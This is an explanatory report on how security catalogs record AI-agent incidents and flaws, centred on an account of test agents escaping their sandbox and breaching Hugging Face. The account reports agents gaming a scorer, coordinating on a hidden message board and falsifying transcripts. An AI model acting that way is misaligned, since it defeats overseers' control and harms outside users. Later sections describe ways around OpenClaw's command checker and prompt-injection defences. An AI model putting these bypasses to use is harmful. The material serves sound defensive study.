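### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, during ExploitGym. In this test, agents try to exploit 898 known software flaws. OpenAI's agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products. They had no direct internet access but could install software through Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI hosted.

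According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents exploited flaws in Artifactory to reach the internet from 8 July. They found Hugging Face users' credentials already exposed online, then uploaded datasets designed to make Hugging Face's servers leak data and run commands. By 13 July they had run code on 41 production workers (the programs that process datasets) and copied four private code repositories.

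METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents communicated through an improvised message board in Artifactory, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. These figures are approximate because the investigators, from an outside evaluator, spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the transcripts.

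In an early public account, OpenAI said the agents were trying to obtain the test's solutions. According to METR, however, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The agents had already worked out how to generate the codes that counted as answers, but wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had obtained them.

Both accounts cite impossible tasks as a cause. According to OpenAI, the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

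### Which entries would have led a tester to look

No catalog entry seems to describe the whole event in advance, but several could have prompted a useful test:

| Catalog | Closest entry | What a tester might have checked |
|---|---|---|
| CVE | None for the new flaws in Artifactory | Whether OpenAI had patched other known flaws |
| CWE | Server-side request forgery | Whether Artifactory would fetch outside addresses for an isolated agent |
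| ATLAS | Escape to Host | Whether someone could use an agent to get out of its sandbox |
| OWASP agent list | ASI10, rogue agents | Whether agents stay within their assigned task |
| METR's incident list | Cheating | Whether agents take forbidden shortcuts |

The CWE entry is probably the most useful for finding the route. Server-side request forgery means getting a server to fetch something the attacker can't reach directly, and agents had used such a flaw in Artifactory that May. CVE would have helped with a separate attack on OpenAI's systems on 19 July, in which agents adapted a public exploit for a recent Linux flaw, CVE-2026-53362. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the operator's speed and autonomy were new, not its techniques. A conventional security tester could therefore have found some of the weak points without expecting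 an agent to use them.

ATLAS is less helpful here because MITRE describes its tactics in terms of an adversary. For example, PromptRiskDB's copy of the Escape to Host entry describes ways an adversary may leave a sandbox through an AI system. A tester could treat the agent itself as the adversary, but the entry doesn't mention this approach.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list that appears to predate the break-in, may have been the best public clue about motive. It includes more than 100 solutions that METR judged to be cheating. A tester who combined that list with the CWE entry might have thought to give an agent an impossible task and watch whether it attacked the package store. The tester would still have missed the cooperation between agents if they ran only one at a time.

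OpenAI's own records contained a much more specific warning. On 12 May an agent left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for a file. By 26 May agents had used Artifactory to reach the internet, and around that time an internal team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June, after another alert, on-call staff advised that the test could continue. Agents then overloaded Artifactory, which failed on 4 July. OpenAI blocked the paths it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July, but a day later the agents had a new message board. A company should therefore turn its own near misses into tests immediately, rather than wait for a public catalog to record something similar.

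### How the catalogs recorded it afterwards

The AI Incident Database (2026) created its record of the break-in on 22 July, the day after OpenAI publicly acknowledged its agents' role. The current version, *Incident 1604* (2026), links 12 reports and has a timeline that runs to late September.

The OECD's monitor, which collects news automatically, has at least three entries for the same break-in at Hugging Face: *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026) and *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026). The last also covers incidents involving Meta's and Anthropic's models. Anyone who counted entries would count the break-in three times, an error that the Agent Incident Registry's merging rules are meant to prevent.

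It is less clear whether ATLAS includes the break-in. The highest-numbered case studies in MITRE's July 2026 data describe researchers' attacks on ChatGPT and Claude Code, but a later monthly release may have added it. CVE now lists one of the Artifactory flaws that the agents discovered as CVE-2026-66384. That record can help other companies patch Artifactory, but it isn't meant to explain why agents attacked it.

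Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) may be the most useful account for testers. It explains how the agents got in and moved between systems, with examples of the commands they ran. A team could reproduce parts of the intrusion on an isolated copy of its own network.

### What a passed test supports

In 2026, after the break-in, OpenAI built an evaluation of how often a model compromises systems outside its task during ExploitGym. Unlike in InjecAgent, no attacker supplies the instruction, but the evaluation covers only one narrow setting. In preliminary experiments, using the system prompt and surrounding software from OpenAI's products could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its products are safer than its research systems, but the result also shows that a model's score means little without its configuration.

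Tests should also give an agent as much time as it will have in normal use. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board when they could reason for longer, so a team that stops each test after five minutes might pass an agent that would misbehave after five hours.

The evidence must also come from outside the agent. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, making it look as if they had run a different command. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs used by its graders and monitors.

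A passed test shows only that the recorded attacks failed against the tested version in the tested configuration. For the invoice assistant, testers could justifiably report that the version tested on 1 December, with payments limited to approved suppliers, resisted nine classes of attack in all 20 runs of each, failed 9 of 20 runs against a tenth, and was not tested against six others. If the company later lets the assistant add new suppliers, these results no longer apply to the assistant in use.

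## Fixing the class of flaw rather than the single entry

Retesting an agent after a repair can confirm that the recorded attack no longer works. A catalog would be much more useful if recording and repairing flaws also made later software safer. Researchers have studied whether this happens in conventional software by following the same programs over many years.

### Whether old code runs out of flaws

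In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter (2006) traced 140 flaws reported in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long prioritised security, between 1998 and 2005. They searched the source code's history for the version that introduced each flaw and the version that fixed it. The earliest version they studied already contained 87 of the flaws (62%). Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, a statistically significant drop.

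People took at least 2.6 years to report half of the old flaws. Only one of seven statistical models fitted the data, and it implied that about a third of the old flaws were still undiscovered after seven and a half years.

Rescorla had found little sign that programs run out of flaws. Ozment and Schechter point out that his database often omitted the old versions a flaw affected, which could make old flaws look new. Their own data has problems too. They couldn't measure how hard people were searching, and they sometimes counted several related flaws as one, which may exaggerate the decline. They also deliberately chose a project likely to do well.

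In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox. Both programs became safer, but today's developers didn't necessarily write safer code than their predecessors. Developers on the two projects tended to make similar mistakes, especially in managing memory. XRDS's *Measuring the Occurrence of Security Bugs through Software Evolution* found no significant overall rise or fall in security bugs across projects, although some projects showed strong trends.

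Fixing flaws one at a time seems to make stable code safer but to do less for new code. Agent software has a lot of new code, as the hundreds of Codex releases in 2026 suggest.

### Classes that persist and classes that shrink

Cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's code runs in another visitor's browser, ranks first in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025). SQL injection rose from third to second. According to MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025), almost 1,000 more CVE records listed SQL injection than in the previous year's data. Some of that increase reflects the overall growth in CVEs, and MITRE also changed how it counts classes, so the ranks aren't strictly comparable between years. They show that old mistakes are still very common, but not whether programmers now make them more often.

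Attackers favour a somewhat different set of flaws. Operating system command injection is ninth on the general list but first among exploited flaws in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Insights* (2025). Zorz (2026), in *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes*, reports that 41.5% of the entries in CISA's list of exploited flaws belong to "stubborn" classes, which have been in the Top 25 nearly every year since 2019. Lagonsin (2026), in *CISA warns of persistent software flaws in exploits*, gives the same figure for classes that experts called "unforgivable" nearly two decades ago. CISA blames the way companies develop software, since the remedies are well known.

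The remedy for SQL injection is the parameterised query. Suppose an online shop looks up orders by pasting whatever a visitor types into a database command. A visitor who types database code instead of an order number could make the database return everyone's orders. With a parameterised query, the shop's software sends a fixed command with a gap in it and sends the visitor's text separately. The database works out the structure of the command before it fills the gap, so the text can't change that structure, even if the attack is one that nobody has recorded.

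SQL injection probably persists because databases still accept commands that developers build by joining pieces of text. Memory-safe programming languages leave developers less choice. In C or C++, a program can accidentally write outside the memory set aside for it. Rust's compiler and runtime checks prevent most such errors unless the developer marks a section of code as "unsafe".

Google has been writing more of Android's new code in Rust. Android's memory safety flaws fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 by 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025). *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that in 2025 they made up less than 20% of Android's flaws for the first time. Google didn't have to rewrite all the old code to achieve this. The OpenBSD results suggest this is because people gradually find the flaws in old code, and Android's new code added few.

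Google has found one potential memory safety flaw in about 5 million lines of Android's Rust, and fixed it before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 for its C and C++ code. A rate based on one flaw is imprecise, but the upper end of a 95% confidence interval is only about 1.1 per million lines. A more serious problem with the comparison is that people have had much longer to search the C and C++ code, though that seems unlikely to account for a gap this large.

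Using Rust also seems to have saved Google some work. Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review, and Google rolled back medium and large ones about a quarter as often as comparable C++ changes. Developers still have to learn the language, and Rust doesn't prevent most of the other classes, which now account for over 80% of Android's flaws.

### Detectors trained on past CVEs

Finding each mistake automatically would be less disruptive than changing a language or a design. Researchers have trained models for this on code from past CVEs, labelled as vulnerable or safe. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (2024) tested such models on PrimeVul, which has more accurate labels and a more realistic share of vulnerable code than earlier datasets. Detectors are usually scored by F1, which is high only if they find most of the flaws and raise few false alarms. One model scored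 68% on an older dataset and 3% on PrimeVul.

The paper also measured how many flaws a detector misses when it wrongly flags no more than 0.5% of safe functions. That limit is reasonable, because a project with 100,000 safe functions would still get up to 500 false alarms. *Vulnerability Detection in Popular Programming Languages with Language Models* (2024) describes a related weakness found with another collection, DiverseVul. The detectors had trouble with projects that weren't in their training data.

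Newer models have improved, but in *SecCodePRM* (2026), general-purpose models still had limited success at finding flaws in partial code. The larger GPT-oss-120B raised fewer false alarms but still missed many flaws. A much smaller model trained specifically for code security did best, so specialised training evidently still helps.

Agents that can explore and run a whole program do much better. In the 2026 tests by Shi, Rheem and colleagues, they often found flaws without seeing any record. The agents ran on general models, which had probably read many CVEs in training, so we can't tell from the results how much the catalogs contributed. Better detection also doesn't stop developers from making the same mistake again.

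### The 470 OpenClaw advisories

OpenClaw, the open-source agent that MITRE investigated for attack techniques, can run commands on its user's computer and take instructions through messaging apps. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) classifies 470 security advisories filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026. A coordinated audit produced the first 73. Another 150 arrived in the last twelve days of February, while the developers were still merging earlier patches.

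The classification has two axes. One is the part of the system where the flaw occurs, with ten possibilities. The other is the stage of an attack at which the flaw is useful:

- getting hostile content into the system
- manipulating what the model reads
- running commands
- stealing credentials
- gaining privileges
- doing the final harm

Five of these stages come from MITRE's ATT&CK. Suwansathit and colleagues added the manipulation stage because an attacker can redirect an agent without running any code. The grid helps a designer see where a defence could interrupt an attack. It doesn't include the number of advisories for each combination, so it can't show which combinations are most common.

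| Part of OpenClaw | February snapshot | By 15 April |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway, which connects the other parts | 40 (21.1%) | 121 (25.7%) |
| Messaging channels | 35 (18.4%) | 119 (25.3%) |
| Command checker | 46 (24.2%) | 77 (16.4%) |
| Tool calls | 40 (21.1%) | 69 (14.7%) |
| Container, which isolates commands | 17 (8.9%) | 39 (8.3%) |
| Plugins and skills | 7 (3.7%) | 28 (6.0%) |
| Text the model reads | 5 (2.6%) | 11 (2.3%) |
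| Three other parts | 0 | 6 (1.3%) |
| Total | 190 | 470 |

The command checker fell from first place to third, although its count rose by 31. It decides whether a command is on the user's approved list before the agent runs it. Suwansathit and colleagues trace its many flaws to one assumption, that software can tell what a command will do by examining its text. They describe three ways around the checker in detail:

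- **Split commands:** In some positions, the shell (the program that interprets commands) deletes a backslash followed by a line break and joins the text on either side. The checker didn't account for this, so an attacker could use it to hide a second command inside an approved one.
- **Programs that run other programs:** BusyBox is one program that can act as many different tools, including a shell. If a user permanently approved one shell command run through BusyBox, the checker approved BusyBox itself. The agent could then use it to run anything.
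- **Shortened options:** The checker blocked the sorting tool's option `--compress-program`, which makes it launch another program. It allowed `--compress-prog`, which the tool treats as the same option.

OpenClaw's developers fixed these three flaws separately between 22 and 24 February. Each fix added one more fact about how commands work to the checker. A longer list of forbidden text would have the same limitation, because Unix tools can be combined in so many ways that someone can probably find a case it omits.

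One design fault can produce 77 advisories this way, but the number alone doesn't prove that it did, since a component can also attract many reports because many people examine it. Suwansathit and colleagues explain only a few of the 77 in detail. A stronger test would be to count how many of the 77 a proposed redesign would have prevented.

One possible redesign is to start approved programs directly, without a shell. That would deal with split commands, because no shell would rejoin the text. It wouldn't by itself deal with BusyBox or shortened options, because approved programs would still interpret their own arguments. A more thorough repair would replace free-form commands with a small set of fixed actions, such as sorting a named file. The agent would then be safer but less useful, because users value its ability to run commands nobody planned for.

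Even a perfect command checker would not stop every attack. One malicious add-on claimed to provide financial data and told the agent that the user had to install another program first. If the user followed the agent's instructions, the attacker's code ran without the checker examining it.

### Langflow's repeated repairs

Langflow is an open-source tool for building agents from Python components. Users can supply their own code, so the server has to run code that Langflow's developers have never seen. CVE-2025-3248 describes a flaw in a route for checking code, which let anyone who could reach the server run commands on it. The developers fixed this by requiring a login.

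Later flaws got around that protection. CVE-2025-34291 let a malicious web page take over a logged-in user's session and then use Langflow's ordinary code-running features. CVE-2026-33017 affected a different route, which let visitors run a public agent without an account. The route also accepted a visitor's own version of the agent, including any Python code in it, and the server ran that code without a sandbox.

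The last record distinguishes its flaw from the one in 2025. That distinction is right for someone installing patches, because each flaw needed its own fix. A designer would do better to group all three, because in each case the server ran a stranger's code with the server's privileges once the stranger got past the access check. Running the code in an isolated process with no credentials would limit the damage if an access check failed again, but it would also make Langflow slower and harder to use, because many components need credentials.

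### From a pile of entries to a repair

A catalog's users can look for a class repair in four steps:

1. **Group the entries by root cause.** Entries belong together if one change would have prevented them, even if their effects differ. CWE grew out of a similar exercise. MITRE's *Twenty Years of Community-Developed Cybersecurity Weakness Knowledge* describes how an early project sorted more than 1,500 CVE records into about 290 types. In OpenClaw, 13 of the February advisories concerned strangers who could pass as approved contacts on different messaging services.
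2. **Name the assumption that failed.** For those 13, it was that a display name or username reliably identifies the sender. On Nextcloud Talk, anyone could change their display name to "alice" and pass a check meant for the real Alice. OpenClaw's automated tests had confirmed that matching by name worked, because the developers regarded it as a feature.
3. **Change the design.** OpenClaw's developers removed names from the check and kept only permanent account identifiers. They did this separately for each service. Suwansathit and colleagues argue that one shared identity check would have prevented all 13 flaws. For Telegram, the developers also supplied a tool that converts usernames in old settings to permanent numbers, since the change would otherwise have locked out legitimate contacts.
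4. **Check whether new entries of that kind stop.** This takes more than watching the count, because people may simply have stopped looking.

The command checker shows why the last step is difficult. It accounted for 24% of the advisories in the February snapshot but 11% (31 of 280) of those added by April. The patches may have worked, or researchers may have turned to the gateway and messaging channels. Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010) found in *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* that how quickly people discover a program's flaws depends much more on factors outside the program than on its quality.

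A team can get better evidence that a repair worked by paying people to attack the redesigned part and recording how long they spent and what they tried. The team should ask them to break the named assumption in new ways instead of repeating the old attacks. If they find nothing while flaws keep turning up in other parts of the program, the repair probably worked.

### Whether prompt injection can have a structural fix

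Language models have no equivalent of the parameterised query, because they receive instructions and data together. An agent may also need to act on what it reads, for example when a user asks it to follow the directions in an email.

The number of entries for prompt injection doesn't show how important it is. Text the model reads accounted for only 11 of the 470 OpenClaw advisories, so a team that fixed the largest classes first would leave prompt injection until nearly last. Yet a successful injection can make the agent misuse tools it has permission to use.

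One approach is to train the model to treat marked sections as data. Suwansathit and colleagues cite StruQ, which separates the developer's prompt from outside data in this way. The protection depends on the model learning the distinction, whereas a database enforces it. Meta SecAlign, also trained to ignore instructions in the data section, failed against nearly all the adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues.

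Another approach is to record where each piece of text came from. OpenClaw used to store messages from other agents as if the user had typed them. Its developers added a label with three possible origins: an outside user, another session or the system itself. OpenClaw can enforce some of these distinctions, for instance by keeping other agents' messages out of a session's long-term memory. It also adds a short note to each message to warn the model, but the model might ignore it.

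Suwansathit and colleagues propose labelling all text that reaches the model and using those labels to decide which tool calls to allow. Once a model has read a user's request and a hostile email together, though, nobody can reliably tell which of them led to a particular call. The software could treat every action as untrusted after the agent reads outside text, but then an email assistant couldn't send a reply without asking the user.

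A stricter design keeps outside text away from the model that chooses the actions. CaMeL, published in 2025 by researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, works this way. For an assistant that pays invoices, the process would be roughly as follows:

1. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to find the invoice, read the amount and account number, and prepare the payment.
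2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the invoice and fills in those values.
3. Ordinary software runs the program, keeps track of where each value came from and applies fixed rules, such as paying only approved suppliers.

A hidden instruction to email the company's files can't add a step to the program, whatever its wording. The design comes close to a parameterised query, but the attacker can still influence the values. A false invoice from an approved supplier's hacked account might pass every rule. The design also doesn't suit requests where the agent must read the outside text before it knows what to do.

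CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's simulated tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence, and typically used nearly three times as much text. Someone also has to write the rules and keep them current. If the rules are too strict, users will get so many approval requests that they may stop reading them. These drawbacks are easiest to accept for an agent that can make payments or send out private data. An agent that only summarises public web pages, with no access to private data and no way to act, could reasonably do without the separation.
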